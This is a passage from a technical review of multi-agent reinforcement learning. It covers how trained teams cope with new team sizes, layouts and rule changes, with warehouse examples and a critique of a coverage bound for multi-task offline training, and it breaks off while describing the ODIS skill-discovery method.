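3. The conductor averages the messages in its group, including its own, and sends the same average back to every member.

An agent with no invitation forms a group of one. Agents learn to send messages that help predict what the sender will see and do next and that leave out other details. Three numbers per message were enough in a hunting game, though ten worked slightly better. Agents use the group average only at the step when groups form, then use their own messages until groups form again. In COPA, a player instead keeps its strategy until the coach replaces it.

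Averaging messages works for groups of any size, but it loses information that agents need in the one-step game. Suppose each message is the sender's skill. In a team with skills of 2, 5 and 6, the average is 4.33, and the agent of skill 5 should stay idle. In a team with skills of 4, 5 and 4, the average is also 4.33, but the agent of skill 5 should act. That agent can't tell the two teams apart from the average, but a coach could give it a different instruction in each.

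Shao and colleagues tried three ways to choose conductors. In the simplest, each agent becomes a conductor with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.4, a team of five has two conductors on average, but 8 per cent of elections produce none. The second way uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that makes similar agents unlikely to be chosen together. In a team of two, the chance of choosing both is (1 − s²)/(4 − s²), where s is the similarity of their features. The chance is 25 per cent when s = 0.1 and 6 per cent when s = 0.9. The third way trains a policy to choose conductors, using the reward that follows. Random election needs no central control, but the other two methods need an elector with access to the whole team, so Shao and colleagues' objection to a coach also applies to those two.

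In a version of the resource game, SOG was trained with two to five agents and outperformed A-QMIX, REFIL, COPA and EMP (a method in which neighbours exchange messages) with six to eight. SOG teams trained with a sight range of 1.0 did about as well at 0.5, while the other methods lost much more. At 0.2 every method did badly. In StarCraft, SOG was trained with three to five units and had the highest win rates with six to eight. Unlike COPA's StarCraft results, these test team sizes not seen in training.

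Results were more mixed in the hunting game. Training used three or four predators and one prey, and testing used five or six predators and one or two prey. SOG's return in the larger games was 9.98, compared with 9.37 for EMP and 7.57 for A-QMIX, but the difference between SOG and EMP is smaller than the variation between runs of either method. Return also seemed to depend on the number of groups. It was 9.90 with an average of two groups and about 7.4 with one or four, though the runs again varied widely. Each catch needs three predators, so two groups suit a team of five or six. A fixed election probability creates more groups in a larger team, whether or not the task needs them.

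### Whether a coach or a conductor is more realistic

Shao and colleagues' objection applies strongly to drones or rescue robots spread over a wide area, but less to a warehouse, where cameras and a wireless network may already cover the whole floor. SOG also assumes that every message arrives instantly and without errors, and that a conductor can handle any number of replies. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that performance may fall when communication fails, but they did not test this.

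SOG and COPA would probably fail in different ways when messages are lost. An SOG agent that receives no invitation continues alone, which also happens in training when no conductor is nearby. A COPA player that misses a message keeps its old strategy. With a high β, the coach sends only large changes in strategy, so each lost message would matter more. A fair comparison would require tests with lost and delayed messages as well as new team sizes.

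### When messages stop making sense

Messages that agents learn to use in familiar situations may mislead them in new ones. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Coordination through Common Operating Picture Integration*, trained StarCraft teams in which a flying scout must help ten ground units find an enemy. During training, the scout and the enemy started together in one of the map's corners. In the hardest test, the scout started near the centre, far from the enemy. The win rate fell from 88.9 to 0.3 per cent for NDQ, a method that learns short messages, and from 62.6 to 27.8 per cent for QMIX, which has no messages.

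Yu and colleagues instead train each agent to build a common operating picture, an estimate of the position and condition of every unit. The agent combines its own observations with incoming messages, and training compares this picture with the true state. This ties the messages to facts that stay meaningful when the starting positions change. In the same test, the win rate fell only from 98.0 to 71.4 per cent.

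Some of this robustness comes from giving every agent the true starting state, including the position of the enemy, which mostly stays still on this map. When Yu and colleagues switched off all messages during testing, performance on maps like this was sometimes unchanged. In one test with moving enemies, however, switching off messages lowered the win rate by about 20 per cent.

Across three maps, the method beat all three earlier message-learning methods in all nine tests with new starting positions. The paper also says that the method beat those without learned messages in eight of the nine, but in the paper's table of win rates it comes first in only five. In one test on the third map, ordinary QMIX won 63 per cent of battles, while the common-picture method won 13 per cent.

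*Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogeneous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sur, Raghavan and colleagues, 2024) develops the method further and reports an average win rate of 0.837, against 0.645 for TarMAC, the next-best message-learning method. These averages include the training layouts, and over the eight new layouts alone they fall to 0.79 and 0.59. On the same new layouts, QMIX without messages averaged 0.66. A simpler system in which agents share their raw observations averaged 0.75, so most of the gain over TarMAC was possible without learning to build a common picture.

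The common picture helped more when sensors got worse. On a map where three units face five, cutting the sight range by a third reduced the win rate of teams using the common picture from 1.00 to 0.94, and that of teams sharing raw observations from 0.99 to 0.11. With a further cut, every team lost every battle. When all units lost satellite positioning on the scouting map, the team's win rate fell from 0.97 to 0.68, although a team trained without positioning reached 0.94. The picture can also be wrong, for example by showing dead units as alive for a few steps.

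The method helps less with changing membership than with these non-object shifts. Sur and colleagues use fixed-size inputs, so they must know the maximum team size in advance, and they call support for a variable number of agents a key unsolved problem.

*TACTIC* (Yu, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) also ties messages to the true state. It first trains the message networks on recorded play with randomly varied sight ranges, so that an agent's view plus its messages resembles the full state. It then freezes these networks and trains a policy at one sight range. In one five-unit test, a policy trained at a fifth of the normal range won 41 per cent of battles at five times the normal range, while the four rival methods won under 10 per cent. The message networks had already been trained on varying ranges, so the test differed less from their training than from the policy's. Each map and team size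 also needed its own training, so these results do not show whether the messages work in a team of a different size.

A newcomer may not understand the team's messages. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mixed agents from separate training runs and found that teams using messages based on human language lost less performance than teams using messages the agents had invented. Agents that share a language can still have habits that clash, since even agents that never communicated did slightly worse in mixed teams.

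### Learning from a coach, then acting without one

Recent work still uses central controllers. *CORD* (2025) uses one to assign roles and criticises COPA's coach for not considering team dynamics. *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model as the coach, which chooses among skills already trained with reinforcement learning. In a study with 15 people, 60 per cent rated these agents the most human-like. That result matters for video games, but it does not show that such a coach can handle a new teammate.

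*PC3D* (Akman and Kucharski, 2026) instead uses central information only during training. A teacher network reads all the agents' observations, condenses them into a few summary vectors, and computes a separate context vector for each agent. Each agent's own network learns to predict its context vector from its local history, and a learned gate controls how much the prediction affects its actions. After training, the teacher is removed and the agents exchange no messages. This method could not solve the one-step game, which provides no history from which to infer a newcomer's skill. In a longer task, a robot might infer from repeated congestion that the team has grown.

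PC3D was trained with up to eight agents and tested with nine and ten. In a landmark-covering game, its average return was −79.2, compared with −86.1 for MAPPO. In the RWARE warehouse, it scored 7.7, compared with 6.2 for independent learning and 2.8 for MAPPO. The warehouse scores varied by about 3 points between runs, so PC3D's lead over independent learning is uncertain.

It is also unclear how much agents gain from imitating the teacher's vectors. Without the training signal for imitation, the return was −80.7 in the landmark game and almost unchanged in a food-gathering game. The difference was larger in the warehouse, 6.1 against 7.7, but still within the variation between runs.

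Akman and Kucharski did not compare PC3D with COPA or SOG, because they limited their comparison to methods that need no communication after training. Their agents are all of one kind and the team stays the same throughout each episode, so they did not test the situation that motivated COPA, in which a more skilled teammate arrives while the others are already working. Tasks can also change along with the team, but according to *PLATO* (2026), research has rarely addressed both changes in a single learning method.

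## What the object format assumes, and which changes it cannot express

COPA and SOG let a trained team take in new members, as long as the features chosen before training can describe them. Min Whoo Lee and colleagues briefly criticise this condition in *Communicating Unexpectedness for Out-of-Distribution Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that such methods assume objects account for every factor in the environment and require observations to follow a strict format, whereas sudden changes may be more general.

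The object format limits what can be expressed because the designer fixes a short set of features before training and uses it for every object. This also lets the network read a list of any length. Without a fixed, short set of features, a list of objects could describe anything, since a designer could treat an entire warehouse, including its wet floor, as one object with thousands of features.

### Six assumptions behind the list

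In COPA's formal model, Liu and colleagues give each object e a vector of characteristics, cᵉ, such as an agent's skill or the type of any other object. A scenario c is the collection of these vectors. If the agents take the joint action **a** in state s, the next state follows P(s′ | s, **a**; c) and the reward follows R(s, **a**; c). P and R are the same functions in every scenario. Two warehouses with the same objects in the same state must therefore behave alike, and a wet floor can affect transitions or rewards only if some object's characteristics record it.

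Written out in full, the format depends on six assumptions:

1. The world divides into separate objects. Robots and shelves are easy to separate, but a slope or a patch of bad radio reception has no clear edge.
2. Every object has a feature vector whose length and meaning stay fixed.
3. Something identifies the objects correctly before the policy runs. A simulator supplies the list itself, while a real building needs cameras and software to produce it.
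4. Every action is either generic, like turning left, or aimed at one listed object. "Lift this shelf together with robot 2" involves two.
5. The dynamics and the reward depend on the objects in the same way everywhere.
6. Agents with the same features are interchangeable. If robot 3 has a worn wheel that no feature records, its teammates will treat it as a sound robot.

The published criticism concerns the division into objects and the fixed features. The other assumptions follow from what the methods do with the list.

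### Five changes in a warehouse

Suppose a team trained on lists of robots, shelves and goals, each with a type, a position and a heading. The table shows what its policy would receive after five changes.

| Change | What the list contains | Signal to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The floor is wet | Every object, described correctly | None until a robot skids |
| An aisle becomes one-way | The same shelves, with the same gap between them | None until a robot enters from the wrong end |
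| A sensor loses its calibration | The right objects in the wrong places | Misleading |
| A forklift arrives | No forklift, or a forklift labelled as a robot | None or misleading |
| Robots must deliver the oldest request first | The same objects as before | None |

After a robot first skids, its history contains evidence of the wet floor, but only a policy trained on slippery floors is likely to use it.

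If a safety system stops a robot from entering the one-way aisle the wrong way, the robot stays where it is. The same thing happens in RWARE when two robots try to enter the same cell and one loses. A policy that has learned to try again after losing may therefore keep trying to enter the aisle indefinitely.

A standard policy receives observations but not rewards, so even a day of mistakes gives the robot no signal of the new delivery rule. If the warehouse rejects a delivery and the shelf stays on request, the robot may bring the same shelf again.

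A missing signal can lower a robot's reward in a way that more training cannot fix. Suppose driving fast gives a reward of 10 on a dry floor and −20 on a wet one, while driving slowly gives 6 on either. If the floor is wet on a fifth of days and the robot cannot tell which, it does best by always driving slowly, which averages 6. A robot that could tell would drive slowly only on wet days and average 9.2.

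But a robot that trained only on dry floors had no reason to learn to drive slowly. Even if its observation includes a friction reading, it may drive fast on a wet floor and earn −20, because it has not practised driving on wet floors.

### When the world breaks a built-in symmetry

Treating objects as interchangeable builds a symmetry into the network, which helps only while the world has the same symmetry. McClellan, Brothers and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *PEnGUiN* for rotation instead of reordering. They used rotationally equivariant networks, meaning that if the whole scene turns by 90 degrees, the agents' chosen movements turn with it.

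Tests in two games with simple moving discs introduced three changes that break rotational symmetry. A faulty sensor shifted the observed positions of landmarks and of the fleeing target by 0.3 to one side. Agents received a penalty for entering the upper-right quarter of the arena. A decoy looked like the agents' objective but earned no reward. The equivariant networks did well in the original games but much worse with the faulty sensor or the penalty. An ordinary graph network, which treats objects as linked points but has no built-in rotational symmetry, lost less performance but was weaker in the original games.

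A format can stop a policy from using information that the observation contains. When only one corner carries a penalty, an equivariant network receives accurate positions but cannot treat that corner differently from the opposite one. If it steers away from the upper-right corner in one scene, it must steer away from the lower-left corner when the scene is rotated by 180 degrees.

PEnGUiN's remedy is to compute two messages for each pair of objects, one that respects the symmetry and one that need not, and blend them:

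message = α × (equivariant message) + (1 − α) × (ordinary message).

A small network sets α between 0 and 1 from an object's position and type. In the penalty experiment, it learned lower values in the penalised quarter, and PEnGUiN did better than both alternatives in the altered games. However, all three changes were present throughout training. The results support relaxing the symmetry when a policy trains in an asymmetric environment, but they do not show what happens when the environment becomes asymmetric after training.

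The effect of a faulty sensor also depends on which positions it shifts. If it shifts every position by 0.3, including the agent's own, relative positions stay correct and a policy that uses only those is unaffected. In McClellan and colleagues' version, the agents' own positions were correct, so the error did not cancel.

### Adding weather and walls to the list

A simple fix is to add an object that represents the environment as a whole, with features for friction or weather. Every agent can observe it, and attention processes it like any other vector. In the wet-floor example, a robot that receives the friction value and has trained on both floors can reach the full 9.2.

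This repair works only for factors that a designer foresaw. Someone must include friction among the features before training, vary it during training and install a sensor that measures it in the real building. If the problem is a strong magnetic field near one wall, the friction feature does not help. The repair is still a good one, because many changes in a warehouse are predictable.

Designers can also list walls as objects. A one-way aisle could be an object with a position, a length and a permitted direction, and robots that trained with such aisles could recognise a new one. The format can therefore express a change of layout, but a network may still use that information poorly. Removing one cell from a wall of 20 blocked cells across a warehouse opens the only way through, yet the list keeps 19 of its 20 wall objects, and an average over them barely changes.

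A network with several attention layers can learn to detect such gaps, but only if training includes floor plans where the gaps vary. If every object attends to every other, computation also grows with the square of the number of objects, so 100 wall cells alone require 10,000 attention scores per head.

### Finding the objects in images

A network can be trained to find the objects in an image instead of relying on a list from the simulator. The usual method is slot attention, which *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes as repeatedly binding a set of vectors, called slots, to different regions of the input. During training, a decoder learns to reconstruct the image or its features from the slots. Ideally, one slot comes to represent the robot, another a box, and another the background.

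Images could supply information that a designer left out, such as the shine of a wet floor. But training a network to reconstruct images does not reward it for finding the objects that matter to the task. *Unifying Object-Centric World Models and Diffusion Policy* (2026), which concerns robotic manipulation, reports that small objects such as cubes often merged into the robot or the background. The method is also trained with masks from images already segmented into the robot, the background and specific objects, so a person has again decided what counts as an object.

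Even a good description of objects may be a poor basis for control. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) trained DLPWM, a model that represents a scene as particles, each with a position, depth, size, transparency and appearance. They trained it on seven combinations of shape and colour and tested it on two others. It reconstructed images of the unseen combinations as well as the familiar ones, with a similarity score of 0.943 out of 1 for both.

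The policies built on these particles did worse than DreamerV3, a method that does not divide the scene into objects. When controlling a robot arm that had to lift a cube, they learned to reach it but had trouble grasping and lifting it. Ferraro and colleagues found that the cube's particle began to change about ten frames before the arm touched the cube, because the arm was near. They suspect that this drift interfered with the policy, though they did only two training runs per method and did not test the explanation directly. If they are right, the problem may be worse for teams than for single robots, since teammates often work close together.

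### Object lists from images in multi-agent games

*Semantic Tracklets* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2021) gave multi-agent policies object lists taken from images, using detectors instead of slots. It found objects by thresholding in simple particle games, and with a detector trained on 12,000 labelled images in a football game. A tracker then matched each detected object to one in the previous frame, preferring nearby objects with the same role. The policy received each object's role and position over the last four frames.

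The table gives average rewards for three agents. The ordinary network reads the list in a fixed order, while the graph network ignores the order.

| Game | Raw pixels | Object list, ordinary network | Object list, graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering landmarks | −654.7 | −392.0 | −381.1 |
| Catching prey | −27.3 | −1.3 | 3.6 |
| Pushing a ball | −349.5 | −345.4 | −217.6 |

The object list accounted for nearly all the gain in covering landmarks but almost none in pushing a ball, where the improvement came from the graph network. In football, a team with five trained players lost by 0.75 goals on average with raw pixels and won by 1.67 with object lists, although results varied widely between runs.

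The policies also tolerated gaps in the list. When Liu, Ren and colleagues removed 40 per cent of the object information at random, rewards fell by 7 to 15 per cent across three games. One reason may be that the tracker keeps an object's last known position when a detection is missing, and an object moves little in a single frame. A detector that had never learned to recognise forklifts would be more damaging, because it would miss the forklift in every frame and the tracker would have no earlier position to keep.

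These experiments show that object lists can make learning from images much easier for a team. Because they used the same games for training and testing, they do not test whether the team can cope with an unfamiliar environment.

Other multi-agent work on learned representations leaves the same question largely open. *Agent-Centric Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that attention centred on the agents improves generalisation, but the method still has to pick out one kind of object, the agents. *From Pixels to Cooperation Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a shared predictive model on several kinds of sensory input, and the gains it reports are in learning speed and cooperation.

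### Rules written in a manual

A camera image does not show a changed rule, but someone can describe the rule in text. In *Entity Divider with Language Grounding in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), two agents receive a text manual along with their view of a small grid. In one game, they must defeat all the monsters of a named team. The manual lists each team's monsters and the weapons that beat each element, and these assignments change from episode to episode. If the target is a fire goblin and "fanatical" weapons beat fire, an agent must pick up the fanatical sword before meeting the goblin.

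The EnDi method relates the text to the objects on the grid. Each agent then divides the objects into those it will deal with and those it leaves to its partner. It chooses its action based on its own share and predicts its partner's action based on the rest. During training, wrong predictions lead the agent to correct this division, so that the two agents do not chase the same monster. Without the training signal from these predictions, the win rate in the hardest stage of the monster game fell from 63 to 41 per cent.

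In a second game, agents carry messages to targets and avoid enemies, and the manual explains which object plays which role. Ding and colleagues tested the agents in both games without further training.

| Game | Change at test | Win rate in training | Win rate at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monsters, hardest stage | New assignments | 59% | 61% |
| Monsters, hardest stage | New monsters and modifiers | 59% | 56% |
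| Monsters, hardest stage | 10 × 10 grid instead of 8 × 8 | 59% | 62% |
| Messages, easiest stage | New role combinations and sentences | 99% | 79% |
| Messages, moving objects | New role combinations and sentences | 81% | 52% |
| Messages, full task | New role combinations and sentences | 25% | 11% |

The monster game is the best evidence for written rules, since with the manual, new assignments caused no measurable drop in performance. Even in the easiest stage, QMIX, which had no manual, won 64 per cent of games in training but 41 per cent on unseen tasks. Without the text, nothing in its input showed that the assignments had changed.

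But the new rules had the same form as the old ones. Each still linked a weapon to an element it beats or a monster to its team, so an agent could apply it by matching words in the manual to words on the grid. Many of the new words were also close in meaning to old ones, such as "sacred" for "blessed" and "puma" for "panther". A warehouse rule like "loaded robots may not turn in aisle 4" would be a harder test if training had never included a rule about turning. In the message game, performance clearly dropped when new sentences described the roles, even without a new kind of rule.

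A manual is also limited to changes its author knows about. It can describe a new delivery rule, but not a sensor fault that nobody has noticed. EnDi still needs objects to be identified in advance, because its grid represents each one as a symbol or a short text. Ding and colleagues chose symbolic games over images for efficiency and interpretability.

### Teams that work entirely in text

With large language models, we can drop the object list and describe the situation in ordinary sentences. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model, the Conductor, to direct a team of other, mostly larger, models. For each problem, the Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step names a worker model, gives it an instruction and lists the earlier answers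 it may read. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer, 0.5 for a wrong one and 0 for a plan that cannot be parsed.

After training on 960 problems, the Conductor beat every individual worker on three benchmarks left out of training, though its lead on coding tasks was too small to mean much. Its scores, with those of the best worker on each benchmark in brackets, were 93.3 per cent (90.8) on competition mathematics, 87.5 per cent (84.8) on graduate-level science questions and 37.9 per cent (37.5) on coding tasks.

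Nielsen and colleagues then trained the Conductor further with random subsets of the workers. Afterwards, using only the weaker open models, it could outscore Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger worker excluded from the team, by almost 10 per cent. But all the workers came from the original pool, so the experiment tested new combinations of familiar workers and did not test unfamiliar ones.

The tests cover mathematics, coding, science and general reasoning. The workers answer in turn, and none of them has to move through a space where a teammate may block it. The results therefore give little evidence about whether text would help robots on a wet floor. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that a future version with other kinds of worker might address robotics, among other fields.

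Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentConductor*, trained a similar system for programming problems. Unlike the warehouse policies, its orchestrating model receives the result when the team's code fails, such as a wrong answer or an exceeded time limit, and designs a new arrangement of agents for another attempt. A robot that received a comparable report after a rejected delivery could at least detect that something was wrong. But the agents' roles come from a fixed pool, and Wang and colleagues gave the orchestrator some additional training when they added roles for new types of task, so it still had to be prepared for new kinds of teammate even though it worked in text.

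### Why a freer format is not enough

Min Whoo Lee and colleagues did not test their criticism directly. They trained two robots in the RWARE warehouse and then either added goal tiles or moved the shelves towards the walls, and an object list could describe both changes. They also proposed a new way for robots to communicate surprises, but did not compare it with COPA or SOG.

Their robots receive a fixed description of the surrounding 3 × 3 square instead of an object list. The description includes robots, shelves and obstacles but not goals, so a robot could stand next to a new goal and not see it. Extra goals make shorter trips possible, but after a short period of further training, none of the five methods compared delivered more shelves than in the original warehouse. An object list that included goals would have given the robots more useful information.

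The moved shelves caused a much larger drop. MAPPO fell from 2.54 to 1.31 deliveries per episode, and independent learners without messages fell from 2.16 to 1.34. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because other shelves block the ones next to the walls. The size of that part is unknown, because no team was trained from the start on the new layout. Still, performance fell sharply even though these teams never depended on an object list.

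The criticism is therefore right that the input can hide a change from the policy. If the features leave out friction, a policy cannot distinguish a wet floor from a dry one until a robot skids, even if it trains with more robots or shelves. But the criticism gives no reason to expect a policy with a different input to do better. Even if pixels show the wet floor or a manual mentions it, the policy must still have learned how to respond, or be able to learn after the change.

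Methods that don't use object lists can have the same restriction. Hu and colleagues point out that transfer methods in general may assume that the old and new tasks have compatible observations and actions. In their view, if a method fails under a change it was not designed for, the failure shows the limit of its use and does not necessarily invalidate it. COPA and SOG reach that limit when their chosen features cannot describe a change.

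## Training on many tasks

The most direct way to teach a policy to respond to changes is to train it on many tasks with different team sizes, layouts and conditions.

### Diversity, coverage and amount of data

Task diversity is the number of training tasks and how much they differ from one another. Coverage is how close the training tasks are to the team's test tasks. The amount of data is the total number of recorded steps, or transitions, from all the tasks.

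Suppose a company plans to run 30 robots in a new warehouse. Logging 10 million transitions in each of ten warehouses with at most eight robots would give more diverse data than logging 100 million in a single warehouse with 28, but the more diverse data may cover the new site less well.

*Universal Policies to Learn Them All* (Sheikh and Bölöni, 2019) was an early attempt at training on several scenarios. It trained four bodyguard agents to protect a person in a crowd, in scenarios that included a street and a shopping mall. Each policy received a code of four numbers, with a single 1 marking the current scenario. This code cannot represent a fifth scenario, and the paper did not test any unknown ones. A policy for unseen tasks has to infer the kind of task from its observations.

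### One model for 28 tasks

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues at the company InstaDeep (2026) measured the effect of adding training tasks. They used 28 training tasks and 34 test tasks from four environments, and trained a separate model for each environment. Two of the environments are level-based foraging (LBF) and a version of the RWARE warehouse in which a collision ends the episode. The other two are Connector, in which each agent draws a path across a grid to its own target and cannot cross existing paths, and SMAX, a simplified version of the StarCraft battles, here with marines only.

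Training was offline, from logs that the researchers recorded at intervals while other teams learned each task, so the logs contain both poor and good play. The models are sequence models, in which the agents choose their actions one after another. The probability of a joint action is

π(**a** | **τ**) = π(a₁ | **τ**) × π(a₂ | **τ**, a₁) × … × π(aₙ | **τ**, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁),

where **τ** contains the histories of all the agents. This makes coordination easier, but the agents must share their histories and choices while they work, so execution is not decentralised. Hidaoui and colleagues name the restriction to centralised models as a limitation.

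They made three main changes so that one model could learn tasks with different team sizes:

- **Padding and masking.** Zeros fill the places of absent agents, and a mask removes those places from the training loss.
- **Shuffling.** The order of present and absent agents changes at random with every update. A place that is empty in one update may hold a robot in the next, which avoids the problem of slots that stay empty throughout training. Without masking and shuffling, test performance on RWARE fell by about 16 per cent.
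- **Task-balanced batches.** Each update uses 480 samples, divided equally among the tasks. With eight RWARE tasks, that is 60 samples from each.

Test performance fell by about 37 per cent when each batch came from a single task picked at random instead of a mix of tasks. Random picking also gives every task equal weight in the long run, so the benefit seems to come from mixing tasks within each update.

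The researchers compared three algorithms that use the same network. BC-Sable imitates the logged actions. CQL-Sable learns action values and lowers the values of actions missing from the logs. Oryx also learns action values but relies on the logged actions to do so. None receives a task label.

### How far the test tasks lie from training

The last column below shows how many test tasks have a larger grid, a larger team or more opponents than any training task or, for RWARE, a larger warehouse.

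| Environment | Training tasks | Test tasks | Outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWARE | 8, with 2 to 8 robots | 12, with 16 or 32 robots | 12 |
| Connector | 10, with up to 13 agents on a 39 × 39 grid | 11, from 18 agents on 42 × 42 to 45 agents on 72 × 72 | 11 |
| LBF | 5, with 2 to 5 agents | 4, with 3 to 8 agents | 2 |
| SMAX | 5, with 3 to 10 marines on each side | 7, up to 13 against 15 | 3 |

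In total, 28 of the 34 test tasks lie outside the training range, which makes this a harder test than most experiments on team size. In Connector, however, the extrapolation is smaller than the grid sizes suggest, because the larger grids are about as crowded as some of those used in training. The test grids have about 0.9 to 1.1 agents per 100 cells, compared with 0.9 to 2.8 in training. In RWARE, crowding does exceed training levels, since one test puts 16 robots on the smallest floor, where training had at most eight. All four environments vary sizes and numbers but keep the same rules and sensors between training and test.

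### The gains in absolute terms

Training on many tasks instead of one multiplied test performance, averaged over the three algorithms, by 5.4 on RWARE, 1.3 on LBF, 2.9 on Connector and 3.2 on SMAX. These multiples depend heavily on how badly the single-task models did. The table therefore also gives normalised returns, where 1 is the best return of a team trained directly on the test task. The single-task column is a rough estimate, calculated by dividing the average of the three multi-task scores by the reported gain.

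| Environment | Gain | Single task, estimated average | Many tasks: Oryx | CQL-Sable | BC-Sable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWARE | 5.4× | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Connector | 2.9× | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| SMAX | 3.2× | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| LBF | 1.3× | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

RWARE has the largest relative gain but the lowest final scores. Its absolute gain of about 0.44 is smaller than those of SMAX (0.57) and Connector (0.50). Still, its policy reached about 60 per cent of a specialist team's return, which is a good result after training with no more than eight robots.

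The robots' behaviour also changed with team size. With two robots on a medium-sized floor, they moved quickly to find shelves. With 32 robots on the same floor, congestion was the main danger, and robots moved out of the way into a corner once they had finished. The model had not been trained on the 32-robot task, so it had applied a strategy for crowded floors to a team four times as large as any in its logs.

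Hidaoui and colleagues emphasise that a value-based method performed best in every environment, whereas earlier single-agent work had found that imitation generalised better. However, the best method's lead over imitation was negligible on LBF and SMAX, and each of the two value-based methods did worse than imitation in at least one environment. Both clearly beat imitation only on RWARE, where the logs varied most in quality.

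### More tasks, more transitions or a larger model

Test returns generally rose as the researchers added training tasks, then levelled off, but those of CQL-Sable on LBF fell. Adding a task also adds its log, so this experiment alone cannot separate the effect of task diversity from that of the amount of data. The researchers therefore kept the RWARE tasks fixed and increased the number of transitions, from about 48 million to 246 million for the full set of eight tasks. Returns on the training tasks improved, but returns on the test tasks levelled off. Using only the better data, from the last third of each recorded training run, had a similar effect.

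Larger networks helped. The researchers varied the network's width, from 116,000 to 13 million parameters, while keeping the data fixed. On RWARE, both training and test returns rose consistently up to 6.2 million parameters. Returns in the other environments, which are easier, stopped improving at smaller sizes. Earlier work on single tasks had found that the smallest of these widths worked best, so the benefit of a large network seems to depend on training on varied tasks.

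These experiments support the claim that variety matters more than volume. They are less informative about whether coverage or diversity is responsible, because adding a task usually increases both. A cleaner test would compare two training sets of equal size and diversity, one near the test tasks and one far from them.

### The coverage theorem

Hidaoui and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the regret of a trained policy on an unseen task:

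regret at test ≤ ε + 2L × distance to the nearest training task.

The policy's regret on each training task is at most ε, the training error. L limits how quickly returns can change between tasks, so if two tasks are a distance d apart, any fixed policy's returns on them differ by at most L × d.

The proof compares the trained policy with the best policy for the test task. Let r be the distance from the test task to the nearest training task. Moving the best policy to that training task lowers its return by at most Lr. The trained policy's return there is at most ε below that. Moving the trained policy back to the test task lowers its return by at most another Lr, so its return on the test task is at most ε + 2Lr below the best policy's.

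For example, if ε = 0.05, L = 1 and the distance is 0.2, the regret is at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.45. If the designers add a training task at a distance of 0.1 and the policy learns it equally well, the limit falls to 0.25. Adding nine tasks at a distance of 0.2 would leave it at 0.45, because only the nearest task counts. Making the training tasks more diverse therefore lowers the limit only if it puts one of them closer to the test task.

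More transitions and larger models can lower the limit only through their effect on ε. This fits the results for larger models but does not explain why extra transitions improved training returns and left test returns almost unchanged.

The true distance is too hard to compute, so the researchers approximated it with two features per environment. For SMAX, these are the numbers of allies and enemies, rescaled from 0 to 1. A battle of four against four is 0.13 away from the nearest training task, and 13 against 15 is 0.51 away. For RWARE, the features are the numbers of shelves and robots, so a wet warehouse would be at a distance of 0 from the same warehouse when dry.

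### What the theorem says about a slippery floor

The theorem's own distance does include dynamics. It is the largest value, over all states and actions, of

|R − R′| + γR_max / (1 − γ) × D_TV,

where R and R′ are the rewards in the two tasks and R_max is the highest possible reward per step. D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two tasks give to any set of next states.

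Suppose R_max is 1 and γ is 0.99, the discount used in the experiments, so no policy can earn more than 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. On a wet floor, a robot that drives forward slides one cell too far 1 per cent of the time, and the rewards stay the same. D_TV is therefore 0.01, and the distance is 99 × 0.01 = 0.99.

The paper's appendix supplies a value for L through a simulation lemma, a standard result that limits how far small differences in each step can add up:

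L = L_R / (1 − γ) + γ L_P R_max / (1 − γ)².

L_R and L_P are the most that rewards and transition probabilities can change per unit of distance. Here L_R is 0 and L_P is 0.01 / 0.99, or 1/99, which gives L = 100. The bound on regret is therefore ε + 2 × 100 × 0.99, or 198 plus the training error, although the largest possible regret is 100. A change of just over 0.5 per cent in the transitions is enough to push the bound above 100 and make it useless. A smaller L may hold for some families of tasks, but the paper does not measure one.

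Changes in team size also violate the proof's assumption that all tasks have the same distribution of starting states. After padding, no starting state with eight robots is also a starting state with 16, so the two distributions do not overlap and their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. The paper suggests adding this to the distance between the tasks. With L = 100, that alone would add 200 to the limit, so the theorem would guarantee nothing for any of the 12 RWARE tests.

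The theorem still helps explain why a policy that does well on one task will do well on very similar tasks, provided that small changes to a task barely affect any policy's return. It does not account for extrapolation, so it does not explain how the warehouse teams kept more than half of a specialist's return with at least twice as many robots. Hidaoui and colleagues warn that the smoothness assumption may fail when the structure of a task changes abruptly, as when a gap opens in a wall. Designers can improve coverage by generating tasks at random, as some researchers do with kitchens, or by selecting tasks with high regret, but a generator varies only the features its designer has made adjustable.

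### Skills shared across tasks: ODIS and HiSSD

Another approach is to look for behaviour that many tasks share. *Discovering Generalizable Multi-agent Coordination Skills from Multi-task Offline Data* (2023) introduced ODIS, which extracts "skills" from the logs of several tasks. A skill is a code that stands for a type of behaviour. For example, one code might come to represent retreating when wounded, though ODIS does not label its skills.

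ODIS learns in two stages, which *Latent Skill Discovery* (2024) sets out in formulae. In the first, an encoder q reads the full state and the logged actions and gives each agent a skill z from a fixed set. A decoder p then has to reproduce the agent's action from its own history and that skill. Training maximises

log p(a | τ, z) − β KL(q(z | s, **a**) ‖ uniform).

The first term is high when the skill helps predict the action. The second, weighted by β, penalises departures from an even choice among the skills.

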